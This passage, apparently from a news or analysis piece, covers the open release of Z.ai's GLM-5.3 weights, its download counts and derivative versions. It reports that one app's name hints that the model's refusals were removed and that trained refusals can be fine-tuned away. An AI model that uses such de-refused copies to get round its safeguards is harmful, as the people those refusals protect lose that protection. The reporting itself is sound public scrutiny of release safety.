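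Publication also ended Z.ai's control over who could use the model. The repository has no gate, so people no longer need to apply to the partner programme to get the weights. Hugging Face has since counted more than 440,000 downloads, and the model card links to 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. The name of one app on the platform that uses GLM-5.3 suggests that somebody has removed the model's refusals. The name is not proof, but anyone who can obtain that copy can test it. Of the three protections that Z.ai announced in August, only trained refusals could be released with the weights, and users can train them away.
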